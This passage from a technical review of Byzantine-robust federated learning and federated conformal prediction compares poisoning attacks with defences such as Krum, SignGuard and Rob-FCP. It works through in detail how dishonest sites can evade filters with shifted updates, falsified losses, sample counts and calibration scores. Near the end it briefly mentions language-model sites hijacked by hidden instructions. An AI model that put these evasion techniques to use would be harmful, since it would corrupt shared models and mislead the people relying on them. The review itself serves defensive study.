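| Trimmed mean | 93.15 | 89.47 | 85.54 | 43.76 | 24.81 | 23.36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.18 | 71.42 | 70.75 | 27.35 | 20.46 | 22.74 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.14 | 92.81 | 92.36 | 42.58 | 21.17 | 38.24 |
| Bulyan | 92.78 | 92.47 | 90.12 | 74.52 | 29.87 | 37.79 |
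| SignGuard | 93.03 | 92.52 | 88.61 | 92.93 | 92.56 | 92.47 |

Noise is easy to detect because it adds up over many parameters. In this experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in every entry. In a model with a million parameters, such a noise vector has a length of about 500, and two of them are about 707 apart. The noisy updates therefore lie far from the honest ones and from one another, and Multi-Krum loses almost no accuracy.

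Reversed updates of normal length do limited damage even without a filter, because the 40 honest updates outweigh the 10 reversed ones. Longer reversed updates would distort a mean more, but they would also be easier to detect.

Some simple attacks succeed when enough sites are Byzantine. In *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, Yang and Imam (2025) simulated 100 sites, 48 of them Byzantine. Krum and three variants beat the plain mean when the Byzantine sites sent noise. All four failed when those sites trained on wrong labels, for example with every 0 labelled as a 9. Yang and Imam suggest that such updates stay close to the honest ones and can cluster together. The plain mean still worked under this attack when the sites held unequal collections of digits.

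### Small shifts that add up over rounds

Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed with inconspicuous updates. In their attack, every Byzantine site sends the same vector, which is the honest mean with each entry shifted by roughly one standard deviation of the honest values. Many honest values lie at least that far from the mean, so the shift looks like ordinary variation.

Byzantine sites can control a median by shifting their reports slightly. Suppose 24 of 50 sites are Byzantine and report the same slightly high value for a parameter. If just two honest sites report higher values, 26 of the 50 values are at or above the false one, and the median equals the false value.

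Krum fails because the false updates are identical. Suppose ten of 51 sites are Byzantine, honest entries vary independently with standard deviation σ, and the shift is also σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2σ² per parameter, and so is the squared distance between an honest update and a false one. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, and it selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores about 78σ² per parameter. A false update has nine neighbours at distance zero and 30 at about 2σ², so it scores about 60σ² and Krum selects it.

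The shifts do lasting damage because they go in the same direction every round. If 12 of 51 sites shift a parameter by 1.5σ, the plain mean moves by about 0.35σ per round, which adds up to 35σ over 100 rounds if nothing in training corrects it. Honest noise mostly cancels out and typically adds up to only about 1.2σ over the same period.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When 20% of the sites were Byzantine and shifted every parameter by σ, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum (to about 20%), 52% with Bulyan (to about 29%), 45% with a form of trimmed mean (to about 33%) and 28% with the plain mean (to about 43%). The accuracies in parentheses are calculated from the reported falls, which must be relative because accuracy cannot drop by 66 points from 59.6%.

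The plain mean did best because it diluted the shift with honest updates, while Krum applied the full shift. In a separate run without a defence, Baruch and colleagues shifted every site's parameters by σ, and accuracy was 20.9%, about the same as with Krum under attack. With Krum, corrupting even 5% of sites cut accuracy by a third. Bulyan can increase the attackers' share of the updates. In the paper's MNIST experiment, 12 of 51 sites were Byzantine, but Bulyan's first stage keeps only 27 updates, which may include all 12 false ones.

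The plain mean is still unsafe, because a single site can set it to any value. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who don't know the server's aggregation rule could have one of their sites send a crude false update and the others send slightly shifted ones.

### Momentum and centred clipping as a reply

The attack hides in the differences between honest updates, so making those differences smaller leaves it less room. With momentum, a site sends a running average m of its gradients g,

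new m = β · old m + (1 − β) · g.

If the noise in a site's gradients is independent from round to round, averaging them with momentum β multiplies the noise's standard deviation by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.07 for β = 0.99. A false update that must stay within one standard deviation can then shift the result by only 23% or 7% as much as before. Momentum doesn't remove differences that come from the sites' data, because a hospital with unusual patients has unusual gradients in every round.

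*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* combines momentum with centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from the previous combined update. In its experiments, this combination outperformed every other tested method under a variety of attacks. Centred clipping also achieved good accuracy without momentum, and the choice of clipping radius (0.1, 10 or 1,000) made little difference. Özfatura and colleagues later found that attackers can evade centred clipping if they account for its reference point.

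### Updates that reverse the average direction

Most guarantees limit the distance between the server's result and the honest mean. Xie and colleagues point out that the result must also have the right direction for training. If the honest gradient is 0.1 and the result lies within 0.2 of it, the result can be −0.1, which moves the model in the direction that increases the loss.

In one example for the median, three honest sites send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine sites send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest site but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

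The same can happen with 12 Byzantine sites among 25. If they all send very low values, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values. When honest values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 13 is on average 1.67σ below their mean, so if an entry's honest mean is positive but smaller than 1.67σ, its median tends to be negative. Xie and colleagues prove a weaker limit of 0.29σ, which holds for any distribution. As the model improves, the gradient shrinks but the noise remains, so the attack becomes easier. Momentum makes it harder by reducing σ.

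Krum rejects very low values because they are far from the honest ones, but it can select small reversed updates. In a second example, six honest sites send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine sites each send −0.1. Each false value has two identical neighbours and two honest ones nearby, so its score is 0.0244, lower than the best honest score of 0.0304. Krum therefore returns −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

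Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 sites. They let the model train normally at first, then had the Byzantine sites send the honest mean with its sign reversed and its length changed. The median failed against 12 such sites, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Krum failed against 11 such sites when their updates were no longer than the honest mean, but it held when they were ten times as long. These are the most Byzantine sites that the two rules are meant to tolerate among 25, so the experiment does not show how the rules perform against only a few.

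The results also explain why both rules had passed the tests in their original papers. Yin and colleagues tested the median against sites with wrong labels, whose values probably fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancelled out. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against reversed gradients that were very long.

Xie and colleagues therefore propose a different requirement, that the aggregation rule's average output must never point against the true gradient. They do not dispute the earlier proofs, which limit only the output's distance from the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum does cover direction, but only while the gradient is large compared with the noise.

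### Updates fitted to the defence

An attacker who knows the server's rule can search for the false update that does the most harm. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang and co-authors treated this search as an optimisation problem. Their attacks on four robust methods substantially raised the trained models' error rates on four real-world datasets. They also adapted two defences from work on falsified training data. One worked in some cases, but neither worked well enough in others.

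The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) exploit any rule that judges updates by distance. In both, all the Byzantine sites send the same altered version of the mean of the honest updates, as *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains. In Min-Max, the false update can be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates can be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update. In either attack, a server that tightened its distance limit enough to exclude the false update would also exclude an honest one.

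In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, these two attacks left every older rule in the table below 40%. Both attacks moved the entries in the same direction as the small-shift attack, but probably much farther. The small shifts were 0.3σ. If honest entries vary independently, the Min-Max limit allows a shift of about σ, because a false update is then as far from an honest one as two honest ones are from each other. The larger shift may be why even the plain mean fell from 93% to 24%.

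### Counting signs instead of measuring distances

Xu and colleagues designed SignGuard to detect small malicious shifts by counting how many entries of an update are positive, negative or zero. Suppose an entry has an honest mean of 0.2σ and the attacker lowers it by 0.3σ, to −0.1σ. The new value is close to the honest mean but has the opposite sign. Many entries of a real gradient are small compared with σ, so such a shift changes thousands of signs while barely changing the distance between updates.

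In SignGuard, the server

1. drops updates shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times that length;
2. counts the signs in a random tenth of the entries, groups the updates by these counts and keeps the largest group;
3. averages the updates that pass both checks, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

Against Min-Max, Min-Sum and small shifts, SignGuard's accuracy stayed within about 0.7 points of the 93.16% that the plain mean reached without an attack. It did worst against reversed signs, at 88.61%. Honest gradients in that network had about as many positive entries as negative, so reversing every sign hardly changed the counts. Under this attack, SignGuard let through 39% of the false updates and discarded 31% of the honest ones. A version that also compares the updates' directions let through only 10% of the false updates and reached 92.48%, but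 it still discarded 24% of the honest ones.

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard against eight attacks, none designed to leave the sign counts unchanged. They acknowledge that the counts may miss a carefully made update whose signs look normal. An attacker who knows about SignGuard has a reason to make one. The main results also come from sites with similar data. If the sites' data differ, an honest site may have unusual sign counts, and Xu and colleagues note that the filter can then remove its update.

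### Copying one honest site

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced in their work on bucketing, all the Byzantine sites send copies of one honest site's update. The server can't reject the copies by their content without also rejecting the original, because they are identical.

The attack makes one site's data count too much. If six of 20 sites copy a seventh, the copied site's share of the plain mean is 35%, compared with 7% if only the 14 honest sites took part. This does little harm when all sites hold similar data, but if the copied hospital has unusual patients, the model is trained mainly for them. Krum is especially vulnerable because identical updates have zero distance between them, which lowers their scores, so it may select the same site's update round after round.

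Wang and colleagues included this attack in an experiment on MNIST with 20 sites, seven of them Byzantine, and half the images sorted by digit. Accuracy stayed above 92% with the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Krum averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 48 points, which suggests that training worked in some runs and collapsed in others.

### Ignoring distant updates altogether

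Centred clipping limits distant updates but still lets them pull on the result. Wang and colleagues argue that this pull biases the result, that the bias grows with the Byzantine share and the differences between honest sites, and that it builds up over rounds. Their truncated-quadratic rule gives no weight at all to any update farther than a radius τ from the current estimate v. The server repeats the step

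new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v), the sum running over the updates within τ of v.

The server calculates τ from the assumed f, the median of each entry and how far the entries typically lie from that median. In the earlier example with five sites, τ settles at about 5.3. This radius includes all four honest updates and excludes E's, so the rule recovers the honest mean of (3, 3) exactly. Centred clipping with the same radius would move about 1.1 away from that mean in one pass, even if it started there. But the truncated-quadratic rule gives full weight to a false update just inside the radius and ignores an unusual honest one just outside it.

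The proofs do not show that the new rule is better. For a Byzantine share δ, Wang and colleagues prove the same robustness coefficient for both rules,

κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))),

which is 4 when a fifth of the sites are Byzantine. This assumes that the server sets τ using the honest mean and variance, which it does not know. The evidence for the new rule is therefore experimental.

In the main comparison, 20 sites trained a digit classifier on MNIST. Six of them were Byzantine, half the images were sorted by digit, and honest sites used momentum with β = 0.99. Wang and colleagues tried six attacks: random noise, small shifts, wrong labels, copying one site, a reversed mean, and bit-flipping, a crude corruption of the update. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes centred clipping as an equivalent rule based on the Huber loss. Maximum correntropy reduces the weight of distant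 updates along a bell curve.

| Rule | Lowest under noise, shifts, labels and copying | Reversed mean | Bit-flipping | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 92.3 | 91.1 | 9.6 | 80.1 |
| Centred clipping (Huber) | 95.1 | 80.2 | 9.8 | 79.1 |
| Maximum correntropy | 95.4 | 81.9 | 11.0 | 79.6 |
| Krum | 91.3 | 93.8 | 50.3 | 86.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 92.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
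| Coordinate-wise median | 92.4 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| Truncated-quadratic | 93.4 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

Three rules that reached at least 92% accuracy under four of the attacks were no better than guessing under bit-flipping. With centred clipping, accuracy was 9.82% in every run, whether five or seven sites were Byzantine. This suggests that training collapsed completely, and momentum did not prevent it.

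The same three rules did not collapse on CIFAR-10, with 25 sites and less sorting, where they reached between 59% and 69% under bit-flipping. But at most four of the 25 sites (16%) were Byzantine, compared with 30% in the MNIST table. The reversed mean was usually the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10. With four Byzantine sites, it reduced centred clipping to 42.2% and the geometric median to 54.7%, while the truncated-quadratic rule reached 68.2%.

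Wang and colleagues chose a version of the reversed-mean attack that suits their rule, which ignores everything beyond a radius. They made the false updates longer than the honest ones, by a factor that falls as the number of attackers rises. Each false update was seven times as long as the honest mean with six attackers among 20, and 34.5 times as long with two among 25. The rule had less of an advantage against attacks that stay close to the honest updates. Under small shifts on MNIST, it reached 93.4%, while centred clipping reached 95.1%.

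### Why the worst result matters more than the average

In the MNIST table, the geometric median's accuracy averages 80%, but every individual result is either above 91% or below 10%. An attacker who can choose the attack will choose bit-flipping, so the server would get an accuracy below 10%. The average is more useful for accidental faults, if the server's operator knows roughly how often each kind occurs.

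A rule's average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. The geometric median ranks fifth of the seven rules by average and last by worst result, but without bit-flipping its average would be 94.2%, the second highest. Adding several easy attacks would also raise its average without making it any safer.

The strength of an attack can also change how the defenses rank. In Baruch and colleagues' experiment, Bulyan did worse than the plain mean under small shifts of σ. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it did much better than the mean under shifts of 0.3σ (74.5% against 55.9%). The networks also differed, so the size of the shift may not be the only reason. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of strength more directly by changing only the length of the reversed updates, and Krum failed against the short ones but not the long ones. Krum had the second-best result in Wang and colleagues'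 MNIST experiment, where the reversed updates were long.

Differences of a few points between rules may be due to chance. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, the geometric median reached 65.6% accuracy without an attack and 70.4% when ten sites sent random vectors, and the attack is unlikely to have improved the model. Xu and colleagues also report the best accuracy reached at any time during training, which hides any later collapse. In practice, a server without test data could not detect when to stop training.

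These comparisons were not independent either. Wang, Xu, Yang and their co-authors each tested a rule they had proposed themselves, and they chose the attacks, how strong to make them, and the settings of the competing rules. Their results are better evidence that the older rules have weaknesses than that their own rules are strong.

The lowest accuracy in such a comparison is an upper limit on a rule's true worst-case accuracy, because an attack outside the list may do more damage. The median, Krum and centred clipping all did well in their original papers but failed against attacks later designed for them. A stricter test would give attackers full knowledge of the new rule and let them search for its weaknesses. Even a rule that passed this test could fail against an attack that the search missed.

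## Experiments with falsified losses, sample counts and calibration scores

A dishonest site can send a normal update but lie about the numbers that go with it, such as its loss, sample count or calibration scores, which the server can't recompute. The effect of the lie depends on how the server uses the number.

### Losses that set a site's weight

Plain federated averaging does not use reported losses, so a false one has no effect. Some methods give more weight to sites with high losses, so that the model does not neglect the groups it serves badly. A site can increase its weight under these methods by overstating its loss. If the weights are proportional to the reported losses and four honest sites each report 0.5, a fifth site that reports 5 gets 71% of the weight. Other methods favour sites whose data the model already fits well, so a site can increase its influence by understating its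 loss.

The method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* favours low losses. In each round,

1. the sites send their gradients, and the server takes a trial step using the current weights;
2. the sites return their losses and gradients at the trial parameters;
3. the server changes each site's weight to wᵢ − β(ℓᵢ − α gᵢ·ḡ);
4. it keeps the s largest weights, sets the others to zero, and adjusts the rest so that they add up to one and none exceeds a cap t.

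Here ℓᵢ is the loss site *i* reports, gᵢ is its gradient from the first step, ḡ is the weighted average gradient at the trial parameters, and α and β are step sizes. A site therefore gains weight by reporting a low loss or by sending a gradient that agrees with the average. The loss matters more when α is small. With α = 0.1, understating the loss by 0.5 offsets a shortfall of 5 in gᵢ·ḡ.

The cap limits how much a site can gain from this lie. With 20 sites, s = 16 and t = 1/16, the server must drop four sites and weight the other 16 equally, so a lying site can gain at most a place among the 16. A higher cap lets the weights adapt to the sites' data but also lets a lying site gain more. In both cases, honest sites with difficult cases lose weight because they truthfully report high losses.

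The paper assumes dishonest sites can send any gradient and report any loss. In one of its MNIST experiments, 40% of the sites falsified their gradients in what the paper calls an inverse gradient attack, and the method consistently kept their weights low. This experiment did not test sites that send a normal gradient and lie only about their loss. The server could discard abnormally low losses first, but when sites' data differ widely, this also removes honest sites with easy cases.

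*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) examines how each site's reported loss changes over time. The server divides the change in loss since the previous round by the previous loss. It flags a site if this ratio is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. The server then reduces the weight of that site's updates for a fixed number of rounds and restores full weight afterwards unless it has flagged the site again.

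In their experiment, five sites with unequal data trained a digit classifier on MNIST for 20 rounds, and one site falsified its reported loss. Accuracy was 41% with plain averaging and 84% with the new method. The 41% is puzzling because plain averaging does not use the losses, so a false loss alone cannot have lowered the accuracy. The dishonest site presumably also altered its update in a harmful way, which the paper does not describe. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about sites that falsify only their loss.

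A site can also pass the check by falsifying its loss consistently. If it reports half its true loss in every round, it shows almost exactly the same relative changes as an honest site, and a rule that favours low losses would give it extra weight each time. The penalty also does not remove a site's influence. If the server multiplies one of five equal weights by 0.1, that site's share falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the site can make up for this by sending an update about eight times as large.

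### Sample counts and the weight they buy

In federated averaging, a site can raise its weight by overstating its sample count. If the smallest centre in the skin-image benchmark claimed as many images as the largest centre has, its share of the weight would rise from 1.9% to 35%. Any size limit that rejected this false count would also reject the largest centre's true count.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call misreporting a sample count a weight attack. A site with an ordinary amount of data can claim to have far more than the others, or a site with very little data can claim to have an ordinary amount. Shi and colleagues tested only the second case, because a server is more likely to notice an enormous claim and ask for proof.

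The experiments used 20 sites to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 4, 6, 8 or 10 of the sites dishonest. Honest sites had 2,500 images each and dishonest ones had 100, but all 20 received equal weight. The images were otherwise divided at random. The dishonest sites trained normally on their 100 images, so their updates were poor but not fabricated.

With six dishonest sites, accuracy was about 52% with the median and with Zeno, a rule that scores updates on data held by the server. Multi-Krum and FABA, which drops the updates farthest from the mean, did worse. With ten dishonest sites, neither Multi-Krum nor FABA converged, and their accuracy was around 20%. The median and Zeno ended about 10% below the result without attackers. Shi and colleagues also compared the weight attack with cruder attacks, using eight dishonest sites. Under Multi-Krum and FABA, wrong labels and reversed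 updates of four times the normal size lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%, while the weight attack lowered it by 20%.

Multi-Krum and FABA probably failed because a site with 100 images takes few training steps. Its update is short and close to those of the other sites with little data, and both rules tend to keep updates that lie close together.

Some of the damage may come from the smaller amount of training data rather than the false sample counts. Twenty honest sites would hold all 50,000 training images, but with ten dishonest sites the federation has only 26,000. A run in which those ten sites reported their true counts would have separated the two effects. Their weight under federated averaging would then have been 3.8% instead of 50%.

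*Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, by Portnoy and co-authors, proposes capping the weights. The server treats every count above a limit U as if it were U. Suppose 16 honest sites hold 1,000 examples each and four dishonest sites claim a million each. Without a cap, the four would have 99.6% of the weight. With a cap, they have

4U / (4U + 16,000),

which is 33% for U = 2,000 and 20% for U = 1,000. The server can base the limit on the median of the stated counts, which lies between two honest counts as long as most sites are honest.

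A cap also reduces the weight of honest sites with a lot of data. With U = 2,000, a hospital with 10,000 examples is weighted as if it had only 2,000. Lowering the cap until every site has the same weight removes any benefit from overstating counts, but it also gives sites with very little data as much weight as the others. Shi and colleagues tested the attack under these conditions, so a strict cap does not protect against their version of it.

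### How false calibration scores change a prediction set

A conformal prediction set should contain the true answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. Its size depends on labelled cases that the model has not trained on. Each case gets a score for how badly the prediction fits the true answer, such as one minus the probability that the model gave that answer. With 99 scores, the cutoff is the 90th smallest, and the set for a new case contains every answer that scores no higher. If the new case comes from the same population, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so the set contains that answer at least 90% of the time.

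In a federation, the sites hold the labelled cases, and the server estimates the cutoff from summaries of their scores. A dishonest site that reports falsely high scores raises the cutoff and makes the prediction sets larger. If more than 10% of the pooled scores are false and have the highest possible value, the cutoff takes that value too. Every prediction set then contains every possible answer, so it includes the correct one but gives no information about which it is.

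Low scores reduce the cutoff, so the sets become smaller and miss the true answer more often. If a share δ of the pooled scores are false and equal to zero, the sets contain the true answer at a rate of

(0.9 − δ) / (1 − δ).

This is 89% for δ = 0.1 and 83% for δ = 0.4. The loss is moderate, but users may not notice it, because a more precise model would also produce smaller sets.

*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested both lies with 40% of the sites dishonest and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage is the percentage of test cases whose prediction set contains the true answer. It also tested adding random noise to the scores. The table compares ordinary federated conformal prediction with the paper's filter, Rob-FCP.

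| Dataset (number of classes) | Coverage, low scores: no filter | Rob-FCP | Average set size, high scores: no filter | Rob-FCP | Coverage, noise: no filter | Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10) | 80.5 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 94.1 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 82.9 | 89.7 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 97.0 | 92.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs (200) | 82.5 | 90.3 | 200.0 | 43.7 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
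| SHHS sleep recordings (6) | 83.5 | 90.1 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| PathMNIST tissue images (9) | 83.7 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 92.6 |

The unfiltered results are close to what the arithmetic predicts, with coverage near 83% under low scores and every possible answer in every set under high ones. (The paper's text describes these two attacks the other way round, which would be right for scores that measure how well a prediction fits. By its formula for the sets, a high score means a bad fit.)

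### The Rob-FCP filter

Rob-FCP works much like Multi-Krum, but it compares summaries of scores where Multi-Krum compares updates.

1. Each site divides the range of possible scores into intervals and sends a histogram, which lists the share of its scores in each interval.
2. The server computes the distance between every two histograms.
3. It gives each site a maliciousness score, which is the average distance to its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours.
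4. It keeps the n − f sites with the lowest maliciousness scores.
5. It calculates the cutoff from their histograms, weighted by sample count.

Suppose four honest sites send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a dishonest site sends (0, 0, 1). We measure distance as the sum of absolute differences. With f = 1, the server computes each site's average distance to its three nearest neighbours. This average is 0.27 to 0.33 for the honest sites and 1.67 for the dishonest site, so the server drops the dishonest site.

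If f is unknown, the server can estimate it. It ranks the sites by maliciousness and tries every possible number of honest sites. For each number, it fits a normal distribution to the histograms that would count as honest. It then chooses the number for which the distribution fits those histograms well and the others badly. Kang and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes more reliable the farther the false histograms lie from the honest mean.

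The filter also worked when sites had different mixes of classes. Kang and colleagues varied how much the mixes differed over a wide range on four of the datasets, with 40% of sites dishonest and using the low-score attack. Coverage was 88.7% to 91.3% with the filter and 78.0% to 85.0% without it.

All three attacks in the table are cruder than they need to be. The dishonest 40% can bring coverage down to 83% by copying an honest histogram and moving only the highest sixth of the scores to just below the new cutoff, instead of setting all their scores to zero. Their histogram is then only 0.33 from the one they copied, where the largest possible distance is 2.

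Such a lie can get past the filter if honest sites differ enough. Suppose four of ten sites are dishonest and honest histograms are 0.3 apart. The four dishonest sites send identical histograms, so each has three neighbours at distance zero and two honest ones at a distance of at most 0.63. The average of these five distances is at most 0.25, below the 0.3 between honest sites, so the server may keep all four dishonest sites and drop four honest ones. Krum has the same weakness against identical updates.

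Kang and colleagues consider sites that imitate honest ones. They argue that a false histogram close to the honest ones can do only limited harm, and that scores from a trained model differ less between sites than gradients do during training. Both points are reasonable, but the false histogram in the example does as much harm as reporting all zeros. The defence therefore depends on how similar the honest histograms are.

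### What the coverage guarantee requires

Kang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, coverage stays within a certain margin of the target if fewer than half the sites are dishonest. The margin has three parts. One comes from sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of calibration cases at the smallest honest site. Another comes from summarising scores in a histogram. The third comes from differences between honest sites and equals

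(M/m) · σ / (1 − f/(n − f)),

where M is the total number of cases at the dishonest sites and σ is the largest distance between the expected histograms of two honest sites.

They conclude that coverage approaches the target once the honest sites have enough data. But the third part approaches zero only if m grows while M stays the same. If all sites collect more data at the same rate, M/m does not change. With ten equally large sites, two of them dishonest, and σ = 0.1, the third part is 0.27 however much data there are, so a target of 90% guarantees at most 63% coverage. As with model updates, differences between honest sites leave a margin that more data cannot remove.

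The sampling part can also be very large. In the same federation, with 10,000 cases per site, ten intervals and 95% confidence, it is 1.08, so the theorem does not rule out any level of coverage. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 4.7 million cases per site. Kang and colleagues still describe their bounds as tight in a test on Tiny-ImageNet. Measured coverage was good on all five datasets, which is stronger evidence for the filter than the theorem is.

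The guarantee also assumes that the server knows every site's true sample count. Kang and colleagues justify this by saying that the server learned the counts during training and sites cannot change them afterwards. But a site may have lied about its count during training, as in the weight attack. The filter weights all histograms equally, while the cutoff depends on the counts. A dishonest site can therefore dominate the cutoff if it hugely overstates its count and alters its histogram only slightly, so that it passes the filter.

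### Protecting training and calibration together

Rob-FCP assumes that the model is sound. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* points out that an attack on training also weakens the calibration filter. A badly trained model makes errors of different sizes at different sites, so histograms from honest sites differ more from each other and false ones become harder to recognise.

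Its method, PRISM-FCP, has each site send only a random selection of the model's parameters in each round. If a dishonest site adds random noise to its update and sends a tenth of the parameters, the expected squared length of the noise that reaches the server falls to a tenth. Sending fewer parameters also slows training, so the net benefit is uncertain. The proof covers noise that is independent of the selection. An attacker who knows which parameters the server will receive can concentrate the damage there, and the paper leaves this case to future work. In experiments on two public regression datasets, coverage stayed near the target under training attacks that used noise, small shifts and reversed signs.

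For calibration, PRISM-FCP adds up each site's distances to its n − f − 1 farthest neighbours, whereas Rob-FCP uses the nearest. The paper presents this step as following Rob-FCP, but the change creates a weakness. Suppose six honest sites each report 10% of their scores in the upper half of the range, three dishonest sites report 100%, and a fourth dishonest site reports 50%. The table gives the sums over five neighbours, using the differences between these shares as distances.

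| Site | Five nearest | Five farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (six sites) | 0 | 3.1 |
| Dishonest, 50% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Dishonest, 100% (three sites) | 2.3 | 4.5 |

A server that sums over each site's nearest neighbours and drops the four sites with the highest sums removes all the dishonest sites. With the farthest neighbours, it drops the three extreme sites and one honest site. It keeps the dishonest site that lies between the extreme and honest sites, because the three extreme reports make that site look more central than the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to prevent this kind of collusion.

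When f is unknown, PRISM-FCP instead measures each histogram's distance from the coordinate-wise median histogram and drops any that are unusually far away. The three extreme sites cannot shift this median because six of the ten sites are honest and agree.

In both versions, each site sends a histogram for the filter and a separate summary from which the server calculates the cutoff. The published algorithm does not check whether the two agree, so a site could send an honest histogram with a false summary. Calculating the cutoff from the histograms, as Rob-FCP does, would remove this weakness.

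### Sites that lie again when a question arrives

In the methods so far, the sites stop influencing the prediction sets once the server has the cutoff. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* studies a system where the sites also help answer each new question. Every site searches its own documents and uses a language model to score the candidate answers, giving plausible ones low scores. The server averages the scores and keeps the answers whose average is at or below the cutoff.

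A dishonest site can report low scores during calibration, which lowers the cutoff, and high scores for a new question, which pushes the right answer's score above the cutoff. In simulations with 16 sites, two of them dishonest, this attack caused five of seven common ways of combining scores to miss the 90% target, one by more than 30 points. Lying in the same way both times does not have this effect, because the scores for new questions shift with the cutoff.

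The proposed defence relies on the same sites being honest during calibration and when scoring candidate answers. All sites score the same calibration questions. The server considers every group of sites that could be the honest one, given that at most f sites are assumed to be dishonest. It calculates a cutoff from each group's average calibration scores and keeps an answer if at least one group's average score for it is no higher than that group's cutoff.

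The paper gives an example with 16 sites, an assumed f of 2, and the question of which material conducts electricity. Fourteen sites report 0 for every calibration question, 0 for copper and 0.1 for wood. The other two report 0.8 for every calibration question and 0.9 for every material. A simpler rule compares the highest cutoff from any group, 0.114, with the lowest average score for wood from any group, 0.1, and keeps wood even though the two figures come from different groups. The new rule drops wood because every site scores it 0.1 above its own calibration score, which puts wood's average above the cutoff in every group.

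The paper proves that the sets contain the right answer at the chosen rate whatever the dishonest sites report, as long as there are no more of them than assumed. If sites fail at random, coverage falls by at most the probability that more fail than assumed. For example, if the method allows for two failures among 16 sites and each site fails independently with a probability of 5%, more than two fail in 4.3% of cases. A 90% target then still guarantees about 86% coverage.

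Every site scores the same questions, so this guarantee does not depend on how similar the honest sites are and needs no sample counts. But the server must have its own questions with known answers, and a federation of hospitals may not have such questions. Honest sites must also keep their documents and models unchanged after calibration. The number of groups grows from 137 with 16 sites and an assumed f of 2 to 43,745 with 64 sites and an assumed f of 3.

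A more cautious choice of f enlarges the answer sets only slightly under this rule. In simulations where dishonest sites always sent the highest score, raising the assumed f from 2 to 6 added about a fifth of an answer per set, compared with about one answer under a simpler rule with the same guarantee. Another experiment in the paper used 16 copies of the language model Llama-3.2-3B as sites, some of them hijacked by instructions hidden in their input text. Coverage stayed at the target level, and the sets had 45% to 75% fewer surplus answers than under the simpler rule. Surplus answers are those that a server able to identify the honest sites would have left out.

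Dropping the two sites that made the most errors on separate test questions made the sets even smaller, but in two thirds of the runs it also removed answers that the honest sites supported.

### Contribution scores

Some federations pay participants according to how much they improve the model. *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) studied false claims in a federation without a central model, where sites exchange models with their neighbours. Each site tests how accurate its combined model is with and without each neighbour's latest training, and sends the resulting contribution scores to a coordinator, which never receives the models. False scores change the payments but not the model, and a site can earn more by overstating its own score.

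A site can lie in two ways. It can inflate the score it reports, or it can send its neighbours a damaged copy of its model from before the latest training, so that the training seems to have helped more than it did.

The defence against false reports relies on several sites scoring the same participant. The coordinator looks for one value per participant that fits most of the reports, treats the few large deviations as lies, and replaces any report too far from its participant's value. To guard against damaged copies, each site tests the earlier model it receives and uses its own if the received one is less accurate. Both defences assume that most members of every neighbourhood are honest.

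Anada and colleagues tested 25 sites on CIFAR-10. The dishonest sites used both methods and added 0.5 to their own scores in every round, and in some tests also to those of dishonest neighbours. When the sites held similar data, the dishonest ones multiplied their total score by up to 4.02 without the defences. With the defences, they could still raise it, but by a factor of less than 2.22.

When the data differed, the factor without the defences reached 158.9. The dishonest sites' true contributions may have been close to zero, which would make the factor very large even though the sites lied by the same amount.

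The coordinator detected every false report. When the dishonest sites acted alone, it flagged no honest reports. When three, five or seven of them raised one another's scores, it also flagged an average of seven, six and seven honest reports per round, respectively, or about a third of the honest sites. Anada and colleagues did not measure how much these mistakes changed honest sites' payments. They ran each of these experiments only once, and none of the attackers tried to stay below the detection threshold.

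### Answers randomised for privacy

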